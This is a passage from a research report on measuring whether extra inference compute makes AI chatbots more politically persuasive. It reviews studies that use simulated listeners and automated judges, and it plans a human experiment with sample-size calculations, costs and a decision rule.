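|---|---|---|---|
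| Listeners have reached their limit | None | None | None |
| The length limit blocks the gain | Little or none | Clear gain | Clear gain |
| Extra compute doesn't improve the arguments | None | None | Clear gain |

Without the known improvement, an experimenter couldn't tell the first row from the third. The same design could vary strategy, number of turns or scorer quality instead of length. Comparing the gains for short and long replies means estimating an interaction, so detecting a 1 pp difference between them would take about 32,000 people, as calculated earlier.

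For the systems tested so far, limits in the task or the persuader are the more plausible explanation of a flat result. The evidence for diminishing returns is about the number of claims in a conversation, and it doesn't show that people would resist a better-chosen argument of the same length. Nobody has yet tested whether longer reasoning produces better-chosen arguments.

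## Simulated listeners and automated judges as substitutes for people

Testing whether longer reasoning makes a model more persuasive to people would take thousands of participants per reasoning setting. A simulated listener, a language model that plays the person being persuaded, requires only computation. Researchers also use language models as judges that read a message or conversation and score how persuasive it is. Either method makes very large samples practical, but the results apply to people only if the model responds as people do.

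### What a large simulated sample measures

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) makes the statistical case for simulation. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, its formula gives a power of about 52% with 100 human responses and more than 99.9% with 1,000 simulated responses.

That is the power to detect an effect on the simulated listener. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the average amounts by which the simulation overstates people's final attitudes at the cheaper and costlier settings. As the number of trials grows, the estimate approaches

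$$\text{simulated gain} = \text{human gain} + (u_B - u_A).$$

An error cancels out if it is the same at both compute settings, but running more trials does not remove an error that differs between them. Suppose that extra compute increases persuasion by 0.5 pp with people but by 2 pp with simulated listeners. With a million simulated conversations per setting and a standard deviation of 16 points, the 95% interval would run from about 1.96 to 2.04 pp, which excludes the gain with people.

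Simulated participants seem to commonly show effects that people do not. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews a comparison covering 156 psychology and management experiments. Language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Some of those may be real effects that small human samples missed. But the models also overestimated effect sizes on average, both in that comparison and in a separate one of 70 survey experiments. Such a simulation could easily show a gain in persuasion from more inference compute that would not appear with human listeners.

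### Thinking and persuasion between models

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Disagreements in Reasoning*, tested whether thinking makes a model more persuasive, using other models as the listeners. (The paper's latest version is *Reasoning or Rambling?*, mentioned earlier.) They used seven models. Three of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B, can reply with or without thinking first, which made ten versions that tried to persuade one another.

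The factual task used almost 10,000 multiple-choice exam questions. Zhao and colleagues kept the questions that the listener had first answered correctly, and the persuader then argued for a particular wrong answer. The opinion task used 1,000 claims that a listener could support, oppose or be neutral about, and the target was one step from its first answer. For both tasks, the score was

$$\text{persuasion rate} = \frac{\text{final answers that match the persuader's target}}{\text{questions tested}}.$$

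One point on this measure means that one more answer in every hundred matches the target, so it isn't comparable to a point on an attitude scale.

Private thinking had mixed effects. On the factual questions, the first version of the paper reports that it changed the persuasion rate by an average of −7.4 points for Gemini, −1.9 for Qwen and +2.1 for Hunyuan. The latest version reports similar changes of −8.7, −2.4 and +1.7. Zhao and colleagues suggest that thinking may have put conflicting content into the messages. This is plausible for factual questions, because a model that thinks longer about a wrong answer may keep coming across the right one. A chatbot arguing for net zero isn't defending an answer known to be wrong, so the result may not carry over to political persuasion.

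A smaller check on the opinion task measured how far listeners moved towards the target on a five-point scale. Hunyuan moved one listener 93% of the way with or without its thinking mode, and thinking changed the result by at most one percentage point for two other listeners. This looks like another ceiling effect. By comparison, a person who starts at 60 on a 100-point scale and rises by 10 has covered 25% of the distance to the top.

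Showing the listener the reasoning had a much larger effect, raising the persuasion rate on factual questions by 21 points on average. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues replaced the reasoning in Hunyuan's messages to one listener, Qwen2.5-7B, with other material.

| Added to the message | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Hunyuan's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 62.3% |
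| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| The conclusion once, surrounded by filler | about 73% |
| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

Meaningless filler produced 82% of the gain from real reasoning, and filler that restated the conclusion once worked better than the reasoning did. Content still mattered, since another model's reasoning made the message less persuasive than adding nothing. But a human reader is unlikely to be persuaded by several hundred meaningless tokens. If a setting that uses more compute writes longer messages, a listener like this one could therefore show a large gain that owes little to better arguments.

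Turning on thinking in the simulated listener lowered the persuasion rate by 7.8 points when the persuader's reasoning was hidden and by 29.7 points when it was visible. The benefit of showing the reasoning therefore depends heavily on how much the listener thinks. Experimenters must choose that setting without knowing which choice best resembles a person.

Zhao and colleagues also found that more capable persuaders did little better than less capable ones, although weaker listeners were easier to persuade. In the human experiments, by contrast, larger models were generally more persuasive. Zhao's result gives little reason to doubt those experiments, because a simulated listener that responds to filler may not respond more to a better argument.

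### Agreement with people's changes of mind

Two studies from 2026 compared simulated listeners directly with people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. The study paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models then played the original poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view.

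The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching judgements and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, which is 0.5 because half of the replies had succeeded. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, so even GPT-5.5 was right only about 59% of the time.

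The way researchers ask the question can change a simulated listener's answer. All eight models were harder to persuade when they predicted the poster's reaction as observers than when they played the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies as the poster but only about 20% as an observer, though its error rate was about 46% in both roles.

People and models also responded differently to some features of a reply. Both were more likely to accept long replies and replies with links, but people favoured replies that brought in new content, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Confident wording was associated with success among people but not models. Replies that appealed only to emotion succeeded with 42% of people and 24% of models, but only 1% of replies did this.

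The forum's records may miss posters who changed their minds without saying so or only after further discussion, and the models had no information about a poster beyond the post. Better records might therefore show closer agreement between the models and people. But the models' judgments matched one another considerably more closely than they matched people's, which suggests that the models share some errors that averaging their judgments would not remove.

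Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had people talk to GPT-5 about claims such as "social media are making people stupid" and rate their agreement after each of its messages. The ratings fell into two groups of similar size. One group barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on average. The other shifted a lot early on, then moved partly back, ending about 44 points closer.

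The researchers compared three simulated listeners. The first was an ordinary language model, and the second was a language model that also received a description of how the relevant beliefs were connected. The third used a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs whose probabilities change by fixed rules when new evidence arrives. A language model split each message into claims and wrote the third listener's replies, but the network determined how much its beliefs changed.

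To test for excessive suggestibility, Moore and colleagues included a persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. On average, this repetition moved the two ordinary language-model listeners 7.6 and 9.8 points further than GPT-5's arguments did, but moved the Bayesian listener 6.9 points less. In one case, an ordinary listener's support for government censorship of the internet barely changed after a conversation with GPT-5, but rose from 3% to 92% after repetition.

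The choice of listener also changed which persuader appeared best. In a comparison with five leading models, the repeating persuader came first with one ordinary listener, second with the other and last with the Bayesian listener. The study didn't test the repeating persuader on people, but it would be very surprising if they found it more convincing than nearly every leading model. Someone who used an ordinary simulated listener to choose the most persuasive system could therefore pick one that hardly argues.

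It is less clear whether the Bayesian listener behaves like a person. In a test on 76 people's beliefs about one claim, its average error was 14.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 14.5 for each of the two ordinary listeners. Predicting each person's belief from that of another participant with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 15.1 points. Moore and colleagues treat these small differences as a pilot result. A lower error than another participant's isn't strong evidence of realism either, because a simulation that always gave a typical answer could achieve it without reproducing how much people vary.

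### Automated judges and persuasive rankings

When GPT-5.4 rated how human each listener seemed, the Bayesian listener scored 81 out of 100, compared with about 64 for the ordinary simulated listeners and 80 for real people. But the simulated listeners had nearly the same error when tested against people's actual beliefs. A judge's impression that a conversation looks human is therefore weak evidence that a simulation predicts what people will believe.

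Automated judges can also disagree with people about who argues well. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collected 192 debates about UK policy between 13 students and nine versions of language-model debaters. An automated system labelled each sentence as, for example, a claim, a reason or a concession, and a debater lost by conceding the opponent's main claim or withdrawing their own. In addition, 3,234 people compared excerpts from the debates and chose the more persuasive speaker, giving 9,702 judgements.

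The human and automated rankings agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. They put 38% of pairs of debaters in opposite orders. People ranked all nine AI versions above every student, but a student came first in the automated ranking. The AI version that people found most persuasive, GPT-4o with extra planning steps and a database of arguments, came 13th in the automated ranking.

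This doesn't show that people were fooled by weak arguments. Robinson and colleagues let each AI debater decide whether it had conceded, so a model that rarely conceded could do well without arguing well. Many pairs of models also never debated each other. The human ranking is quite stable, but the raters judged which excerpt was more persuasive, and nobody measured whether their own views changed. Neither ranking can replace a comparison of people's final attitudes.

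Before using a judge to compare compute settings, researchers could test it on messages whose effects on people are already known. The test should include pairs that differ mainly in length or style. The 2024 study of single messages found no significant association between length and persuasion, so a judge that consistently scored that study's longer messages higher would be unsuitable. Such a judge could still correlate well with human results overall if most of the test messages were of similar length.

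### Using predictions to make a human experiment more precise

A biased prediction can still be useful if researchers correct it with human answers. Prediction-powered inference does this by combining a small group of people whose final attitudes are known with a larger group for whom only predictions are available. Suppose that $n$ people talk to the chatbot and report final attitudes $Y_i$. A model predicts those attitudes as $f_i$, using only what researchers knew before the conversation, and makes similar predictions $\tilde f_j$ for $N$ other people from the same population. The estimated average attitude is

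$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\right),$$

where $\lambda$ controls how much weight the predictions get.

Suppose participants' final attitudes average 62, and the model predicts an average of 66 for them and 65 for the larger group. The predictions are about 4 points too high, but this error is in both predicted averages, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. The remaining 1-point difference suggests that the participants may have been slightly easier to persuade than the population. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate is 62 + 0.5 × (65 − 66) = 61.5. Researchers repeat this for the other compute setting and subtract one estimate from the other.

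To see how much this helps, suppose that $N$ is very large, so the average of $\tilde f_j$ has almost no random error. The variance of the estimate is then

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2 - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(Y,f)}{n}.$$

It is smallest when $\lambda = \text{Cov}(Y,f)/\sigma_f^2$, which gives

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{n},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and real answers. As Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, put it in a rule of thumb, the required human sample falls by roughly $\rho^2$. Millions of extra predictions cannot reduce it further.

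Randomized experiments allow a simpler method. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, recommend including each participant's prediction in the ordinary regression, alongside the starting attitude:

$$\text{after}_i = a + b\cdot\text{before}_i + c\cdot f_i + g\,T_i + e_i$$

As before, $T_i$ marks the higher-compute setting and $g$ is the marginal gain. If the predictions are useless, $c$ will be close to zero and including them will do almost no harm. The prediction must not use the conversation itself. The higher-compute setting might be more persuasive because it produces better replies, so adjusting for reply quality would remove part of the gain the experiment is meant to measure.

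The relevant correlation is between the prediction and the variation in the outcome that the starting attitude doesn't explain. The table assumes the adjusted standard deviation of 16 pp from the earlier calculations and 80% power to detect a gain of 1 pp.

| Remaining correlation | Reduction in sample | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4,000 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 3,900 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 3,700 |
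| 0.5 | 25% | 3,000 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 760 |

Giving predictions full weight can make an experiment less precise. If predictions vary as much as real answers but correlate with them at only 0.3, setting $\lambda$ to 1 raises the variance by 40%. Arbour and colleagues' regression avoids this by estimating the weight from the data. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) describes a more flexible method that lets the correction differ between kinds of participants.

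So far, predicted answers have only slightly reduced the amount of human data needed. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 predicted answers to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions, which implies a correlation of only about 0.35 between predicted and human answers. In three survey experiments, *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (2025) found that predictions reduced variance by up to 30% with 50 participants. With large samples, the improvement over standard statistical adjustment was only 2% to 3%. At that rate, an experiment that needs 4,000 people per group would need about 100 fewer in each.

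Scoring the messages instead of predicting each person's answer would probably help even less. In the 2024 study, the true effects of one model's messages had a standard deviation of about 3.4 pp. If that held here, differences between messages would account for (3.4/16)², or about 5%, of the variation in people's adjusted answers. Even a judge that ranked every message perfectly could then reduce the number of people needed by only about 5%, because most of the variation comes from the people who read the messages.

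## Experiments that could detect a gain from extra inference compute

Using predicted answers only slightly reduces the number of participants needed, so a test of inference compute still requires thousands of real conversations. A university could afford such a test if it compared very different compute settings. The design developed here needs 14,800 participants and costs about £74,000 in participants' pay and fees.

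### Changing only the compute

The experiment uses its extra compute for best-of-k selection. At each turn the chatbot writes 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 drafts, and a reward model picks the one to send. Drafts suit an experiment better than longer reasoning because computers can write many at once, so 1,000 drafts needn't take much longer than one. They also cover a wider range of compute. Writing 1,000 drafts multiplies the number of tokens by about 1,000, while adding 16,000 tokens of private reasoning to a 300-word reply (about 400 tokens) multiplies it by only 41.

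The researchers keep everything else the same. They use one dated version of one model, because the two releases of GPT-4o differed by 3.50 pp, more than twice the gain this experiment is designed to detect. They use one reward model and one prompt, which tells the chatbot to be as persuasive as it can. They also switch off web search or allow the same number of searches per reply at every level, because otherwise a gain could come from newly found facts rather than from the choice among drafts.

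A program picks the number of drafts at random when a conversation starts and keeps it for every turn. It assigns people in blocks of four who discuss the same issue, giving each person in a block a different number. This prevents any one number from being used more often on easy issues or with people who take part late at night.

For every reply, the program also logs the tokens the model generated, including discarded drafts, and the tokens the reward model processed. The main analysis compares people by their assigned compute level, not by tokens used. Talkative people may get longer replies from the chatbot, so grouping people by tokens used would mix the effect of compute with differences between the people themselves.

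Researchers more interested in reasoning could run the same design on a model whose thinking can be turned on or off, like those in *Reasoning or Rambling?*. Budget forcing gives finer control over how much a model reasons. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used it on two open models, adding the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop reasoning early and cutting the reasoning off at the limit. This method requires direct control over how the model generates text, which many commercial services don't offer.

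### Reply delay and message length

Because reply delay could affect persuasion, the program holds replies at every compute level until 45 seconds after the participant's message. If some drafts aren't finished by then, it sends the best finished one and logs how many were finished.

Waiting costs money, because Prolific calculates a study's hourly pay from the median time that people actually take. Six waits of 45 seconds add four and a half minutes, or about 90p per person with fees. That adds £13,000 over the whole experiment, so it is worth testing in a pilot whether 15 seconds would be enough.

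Half of the participants talk to a chatbot with no length limit. For the other half, the researchers match average message length across the four levels, using daily word targets like those in the 2026 contest with human persuaders. The reward model might score long drafts higher, and a set of 1,000 drafts contains many more long ones than a set of 10. A gain that appears only without the length limit would suggest that compute helps mainly by adding text. The result without a limit is the primary one because campaigns would not have to match lengths and would probably care about that result.

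### How far apart to set the levels

Assume that each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.5 pp, and that the standard deviation is 15 points after adjusting for starting attitudes. No experiment has measured the gain per tenfold increase. But the earlier formula for best-of-k selection, with the value of 0.43 pp estimated for commercial models, predicts gains of 0.66, 1.08 and 1.39 pp from 10, 100 and 1,000 drafts, an average of 0.46 pp per tenfold increase.

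Let $x$ be the logarithm (base 10) of compute, so that the four levels are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let $\beta$ be the gain per tenfold increase. For 80% power, the total number of people is

$$N \approx \frac{7.85\,\sigma^2}{\beta^2\,\text{Var}(x)}.$$

The variance of $x$ is 2.25 if everyone is at 0 or 3, and 1.25 if people are spread evenly over the four levels.

| Levels compared | Expected gain | People in total |
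|---|---|---|
| 1× and 1,000× | 1.5 pp | 3,100 |
| 1× and 100× | 1 pp | 7,100 |
| 1× and 10× | 0.5 pp | 28,300 |
| 1×, 10×, 100× and 1,000× | 0.5 pp per step | 5,700 |
| One doubling | 0.15 pp | 314,000 |

Comparing compute levels one doubling apart takes about 157,000 people in each group, a hundred times as many as comparing the two extremes. Private reasoning of up to 16,000 tokens covers a 41-fold range, which would give a gain of 0.8 percentage points. Comparing the two ends of that range would need about 10,900 people in total.

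The log of actual compute matters for the same reason. If the top setting used only 250 times as much compute as the bottom one, the expected gain would drop from 1.5 to 1.2 pp and the two-level comparison would need 4,900 people.

On these numbers, the two-level design needs about 45% fewer people than the four-level one, but it works only if persuasion keeps rising with compute. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy did not keep rising. On 198 difficult science questions, one model's accuracy changed with its reasoning budget as follows.

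| Reasoning budget (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 41.4% |
| 6,000 | 52.5% |
| 10,000 | 55.6% |
| 12,000 | 54.9% |
| 16,000 | 53.1% |

Someone who tested only 6,000 and 16,000 tokens would find a gain of 0.6 points and might conclude that reasoning hardly matters, although accuracy rose by 3.1 points and then fell by 2.5 between those budgets. The fall represents only about five questions, so the exact shape is uncertain. The best budget also varied with difficulty. On a set of maths problems, it was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest and 7,500 for the hardest.

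Persuasion could follow a similar curve if the reward model picked more overrated drafts from larger sets, so that 1,000 drafts did worse than 100. Suppose the true gains over one draft were 0, 1, 1 and 0 pp at the four levels. The expected difference in the two-level design would then be zero, however many people took part.

A straight line through all four levels would also be flat. The researchers therefore need a second planned comparison, between the two middle levels and the two outer ones. In this example the difference is 1 pp, and 6,200 people give about 75% power to detect it.

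### Participants and issues

Each participant first rates three policies drawn from a list of several hundred. The program then randomly picks one that the participant opposes or is undecided about, say one rated 60 or lower. If half of all ratings qualify and the three ratings are independent, about one person in eight has no suitable policy and leaves with a small payment. Everyone else has plenty of room to move up the scale, though the researchers should still count how many final answers reach the maximum.

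Recruiting only people who initially disagree may also make a gain easier to detect. Conversations in the *Science* experiments moved initial opponents about 1.6 times as far as participants in general. If the gain from compute grew in the same proportion, the four-level comparison would need about 2,200 people instead of 5,700. Planning on the smaller sample would be unwise, because opponents' responses may also vary more. The result would apply only to people who don't already agree, so it wouldn't cover campaigns that try to strengthen their own supporters' views.

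With several hundred issues and a new conversation for every participant, no single topic or lucky message can decide the result.

### A condition known to work

A flat result is hard to interpret without evidence that this particular experiment could have registered a gain. The researchers therefore add a group that should do better for a known reason, and check that it does. There are three candidates in earlier work:

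- The information prompt, which was 2.29 pp more persuasive than a plain prompt in the *Science* experiments.
- A conversation in place of a static message, which added about 3 pp.
- Long, immediate replies in place of short, slow ones, which added 4.2 pp in the 2026 contest.

The largest effect is the easiest to detect but the least useful here, because an experiment that detects a gain of 4.2 pp could still be too insensitive to detect one of 1.5 pp. The contest's contrast also changed reply delay, which this design holds constant, and a static message differs from a conversation in almost every way. The information prompt is closest to the intended effect of extra compute because it changes the content of the replies but not their format.

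The prompt doesn't work for every model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, it made GPT models less persuasive. A pilot with a few hundred people would catch a reversal that large, but it should use the same model and prompt as the main experiment. Simulated listeners can help test the software at this stage, but not the prompt's effect on people.

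In each length condition, 900 people talk to the one-draft chatbot with the information prompt. Comparing them with the 1,550 who get one draft and the plain prompt gives 95% power to detect a difference of 2.29 percentage points.

### What other designs would cost

Prolific's *What is your pricing?* recommends paying participants at least £9 an hour. Prolific adds a fee of one third for universities and charities, and about 43% for companies. The contest's median conversation took 14 minutes. With the added waits and the survey questions, a session here would take about 25 minutes, which comes to £3.75 in pay and £1.25 in fees at the university rate. The next table uses this £5 per conversation to show the cost of several ways of comparing 1× with 1,000× compute, each with 80% power to detect a true gain of 1.5 pp.

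| Design | People | Conversations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation each | 3,140 | 3,140 | £15,700 |
| Four each, two at each setting | 628 | 2,512 | £12,600 |
| Four each, all at one setting | 1,256 | 5,024 | £25,100 |
| Two opposed persuaders per person | 785 | 1,570 | £7,900 |
| 80% of people at one setting | 4,906 | 4,906 | £24,500 |
| One planned early look | 2,830 on average | 2,830 on average | £14,200 |

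When **each person has several conversations**, their answers tend to resemble each other, because some people are easier to persuade than others whatever the issue. The table assumes a correlation of 0.2 between a person's answers after adjustment. If each person tries both settings, that similarity cancels out, and the experiment needs 20% fewer conversations than it would with one per person. If each person stays with one setting, the similar answers add less information, and it needs 60% more. Treating those answers as independent would greatly overstate the precision of the result. In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for the similarity by estimating a separate general tendency for each participant, and also adjusted for how many conversations the person had already had.

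Simulation is a good way to plan such a study. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that its planned analysis detected a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in about 86% of simulated data sets, each with 1,666 people who gave three answers. That difference is 1.5 percentage points if the standard deviation is 15 points.

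Repeated conversations can suffer from carry-over, and there is now some direct evidence of it. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while a persuader argued for the right or the wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet initially got people to choose its answer about 13 points more often than human persuaders did. It then lost about 1.0 point with each further question, while DeepSeek v3 lost 0.8 and human persuaders showed no decline.

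Most of Claude's decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. When people stayed confident in the right answer despite its arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6% before. Distrust from one conversation apparently carried over to the next. If the high-compute chatbot were caught arguing for wrong answers less often, people who talked to it first would trust the low-compute chatbot more, and the measured gain would shrink. The problem may be milder for political arguments, which have no agreed right answers. But giving each person more than one conversation saves only about £3,000, and giving them just one avoids the risk.

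**Opposed persuaders.** A high-compute and a low-compute chatbot could argue opposite sides of a policy with the same person. The high-compute chatbot would argue for the policy with half of the participants and against it with the other half. If the two chatbots' effects add up, the groups' final attitudes will differ by twice the gain, so the experiment needs only a quarter as many people as one in which each person talks to a single chatbot. The design also resembles elections, which involve opposed campaigns. But it is doubtful that the effects add up, because the second chatbot can answer the first one's points, and a person who has heard both sides may discount both. The result would show which chatbot wins an argument, which may differ from how far each would move someone alone.

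In a cheaper kind of contest, people judge which of two replies is more persuasive. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) warn against relying on such ratings because earlier research found that they rarely correlate with actual attitude change. They criticise OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model on these grounds.

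Some experiments use adaptive allocation, which sends a growing share of participants to whichever version is doing best. With only two settings, this wastes participants because the smaller group limits the precision of the comparison. An 80–20 split needs 56% more participants than an even split to reach the same precision.

Adaptive methods are more useful for narrowing down many candidates, such as ten ways of spending the same compute. Hackenburg and colleagues used a four-round tournament to choose amateur persuaders for the 2026 contest. The winners then moved new participants by 7.2 pp, compared with 4.7 pp for ordinary survey workers. Testing on new participants was essential because some winners had probably been lucky in the tournament. Researchers could screen versions of a chatbot the same way, as long as they left the tournament data out of the final estimate.

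A more modest adaptation is to plan one early look at the data, halfway through the experiment. The researchers stop then if the gain is at least 2.80 standard errors from zero, and otherwise continue and use a threshold of 1.98 at the end. These thresholds are stricter than the usual 1.96 because using 1.96 at both looks would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 8%. With a true gain of 1.5 pp, the researchers would stop early about a fifth of the time.

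Hölbling and colleagues call for larger and more diverse samples, including people outside rich Western countries. Several laboratories could provide these by running the same protocol and pooling their data. Suppose 12,000 people take part in total, half at 1× and half at 1,000×, and the true gain varies between laboratories with a standard deviation of 0.5 pp.

| Laboratories | People in each | Standard error of the average gain | Minimum detectable effect |
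|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 0.57 pp | 1.6 pp |
| 3 | 4,000 | 0.40 pp | 1.1 pp |
| 6 | 2,000 | 0.34 pp | 1.0 pp |
| 12 | 1,000 | 0.31 pp | 0.9 pp |

Participants cost £60,000 in every row. One laboratory could measure the gain in its own population precisely, but it would learn little about how the gain varies between populations. Most of the benefit comes from the first few laboratories, and coordinating twelve would be a lot of work. The laboratories must agree on compute levels and questions beforehand, or differences in method will add to the variation.

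### Petitions, donations and lasting change

Campaigns usually want votes, signatures or money, although attitudes on a slider are more convenient to measure. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. Chatbots tried to persuade people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

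The versions that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Both estimates are very uncertain because there were so few conditions. The 95% intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so a moderate relationship is quite possible.

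The results for individual strategies are more convincing. Prompting the model to give information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 percentage points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies did best on signatures, at 23.7 points. If extra compute mostly helps a chatbot find better facts, it might change many minds but add few signatures.

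Measuring signatures would also require a different sample. Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. A sample of opponents and undecided people, which suits the attitude scale, would leave out most of the people a chatbot can persuade to sign.

Signing is also a noisier outcome, since each person either signs or doesn't. Suppose 1,000 times as much compute made a conversation 15% more effective, so that a 10 pp effect on attitudes rose by 1.5 pp and a 19.7 pp effect on signing rose by 3 pp. If about half of the participants sign, detecting the gain in signing would take roughly 9,000 people, compared with 3,100 for the gain in attitudes. With about 1,000 people per strategy, the second petition experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 pp or more, and its best and worst strategies were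 just 7.5 pp apart.

A gain from compute is even harder to detect in delayed outcomes. In the follow-up to the 2026 contest, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, about one seventh of its original size, after a median of ten months. If the gain from compute faded at the same rate, 1.5 pp would become about 0.2 pp, and detecting it would take 49 times as many people. Measuring after a shorter delay would take fewer people.

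| Follow-up | Share of the effect left | What remains of a 1.5 pp gain | People who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.5 pp | 3,100 |
| Five weeks (Chen and colleagues) | 57% | 0.85 pp | 9,700 |
| One month (the *Science* experiments) | 36–42% | 0.5–0.6 pp | 18,000–24,000 |
| Median of ten months (the 2026 contest) | about 14% | 0.2 pp | 154,000 |

About a third of participants didn't return for the longest follow-up, so an experiment would have to start with around 230,000 people. Even that may be too few, because attitudes measured ten months earlier explain less of the variation in the final answers.

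The table may be too pessimistic, because a difference between persuaders can fade more slowly than the effects themselves. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again, AI's lead over human persuaders fell from 5.6 to 1.5 pp, which is 27% of the original lead. At that rate, the ten-month comparison would need about 44,000 answers. The 1.5 pp estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4 pp.

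In a first test of inference compute, a normal budget can cover only the immediate attitude out of these outcomes. A three-minute survey a month later would still be worth adding because it would show whether persuasion by this chatbot lasts at all. It would cost about £6,000 if two thirds of participants returned. It would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the gain from compute in the free-length condition, so it shouldn't affect the main conclusion.

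### The decision rule and the budget

Before collecting any data, the researchers publish a rule that a slope below 0.5 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute is too small to matter. The rule applies to the free-length condition. A slope of 0.5 points adds up to 1.5 points over the whole range of compute, or about 15% of a typical persuasive effect.

1. **Negligible gain:** the 90% interval lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5 pp. The information prompt must also have significantly beaten the plain one, logged compute must have risen at least 500-fold, and the middle levels must not differ significantly from the outer ones.
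2. **Gain:** the 95% interval lies entirely above zero, and the 90% interval extends beyond 0.5 pp.
3. **Undecided:** anything else, except that an interval entirely below zero and extending past −0.5 pp counts as a loss.

The extra conditions apply only to the first conclusion, because a broken experiment could easily show no gain, while an experiment that finds a clear gain is evidently able to detect one. A gain can be statistically significant and still count as negligible if its whole interval lies above zero and below 0.5 pp.

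With 6,200 people spread over the four levels, the slope has a standard error of 0.17 pp. Before the extra conditions, the rule gives these results:

| True gain per tenfold increase | Gain | Negligible gain | Undecided or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pp | 3% | 80% | 17% |
| 0.25 pp | 31% | 43% | 26% |
| 0.5 pp | 83% | 5% | 12% |
| 1 pp | almost 100% | almost never | almost never |

The extra conditions lower the 80% in the first row to about 73%. The result in the second row is undesirable but hard to avoid, because a true slope of half the threshold is close to the boundary between the conclusions. Ruling out a total gain of 1 pp instead of 1.5 pp would require about 13,900 people in each length condition.

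The same rule applies separately to the matched-length condition. A gain with free length and a negligible gain with matched length wouldn't prove that the two gains differ. The experiment can reliably detect a difference between the two slopes only if they differ by at least 0.7 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute.

| Group | People | Pay and fees |
|---|---|---|
| Four compute levels, free length | 6,200 | £31,000 |
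| Four compute levels, matched length | 6,200 | £31,000 |
| Information prompt, both lengths | 1,800 | £9,000 |
| Neutral conversation | 600 | £3,000 |
| *Total* | *14,800* | *£74,000* |

The neutral group isn't needed to estimate the slope, but it helps measure how persuasive the chatbot is overall. At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid, the total rises to about £99,000, or about £106,000 for a company. Prolific may also charge VAT on its fee, though not on participants' pay. Researchers should expect to recruit a few percent more people than the table shows to allow for dropouts, but this adds little to the cost because Prolific doesn't charge for people who return the study or run out of time.

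The cost of running the chatbot is harder to predict. At six replies per conversation, the four compute levels would generate about 8 billion tokens, nine tenths of them at the top level. That would cost about £8,000 at an assumed £1 per million tokens, but £83,000 at £10 per million, which is more than the participants cost. Running the reward model on the drafts would add to this. Researchers with less money could drop the matched-length condition, which would halve both the participant and chatbot costs and still let them answer the main question.
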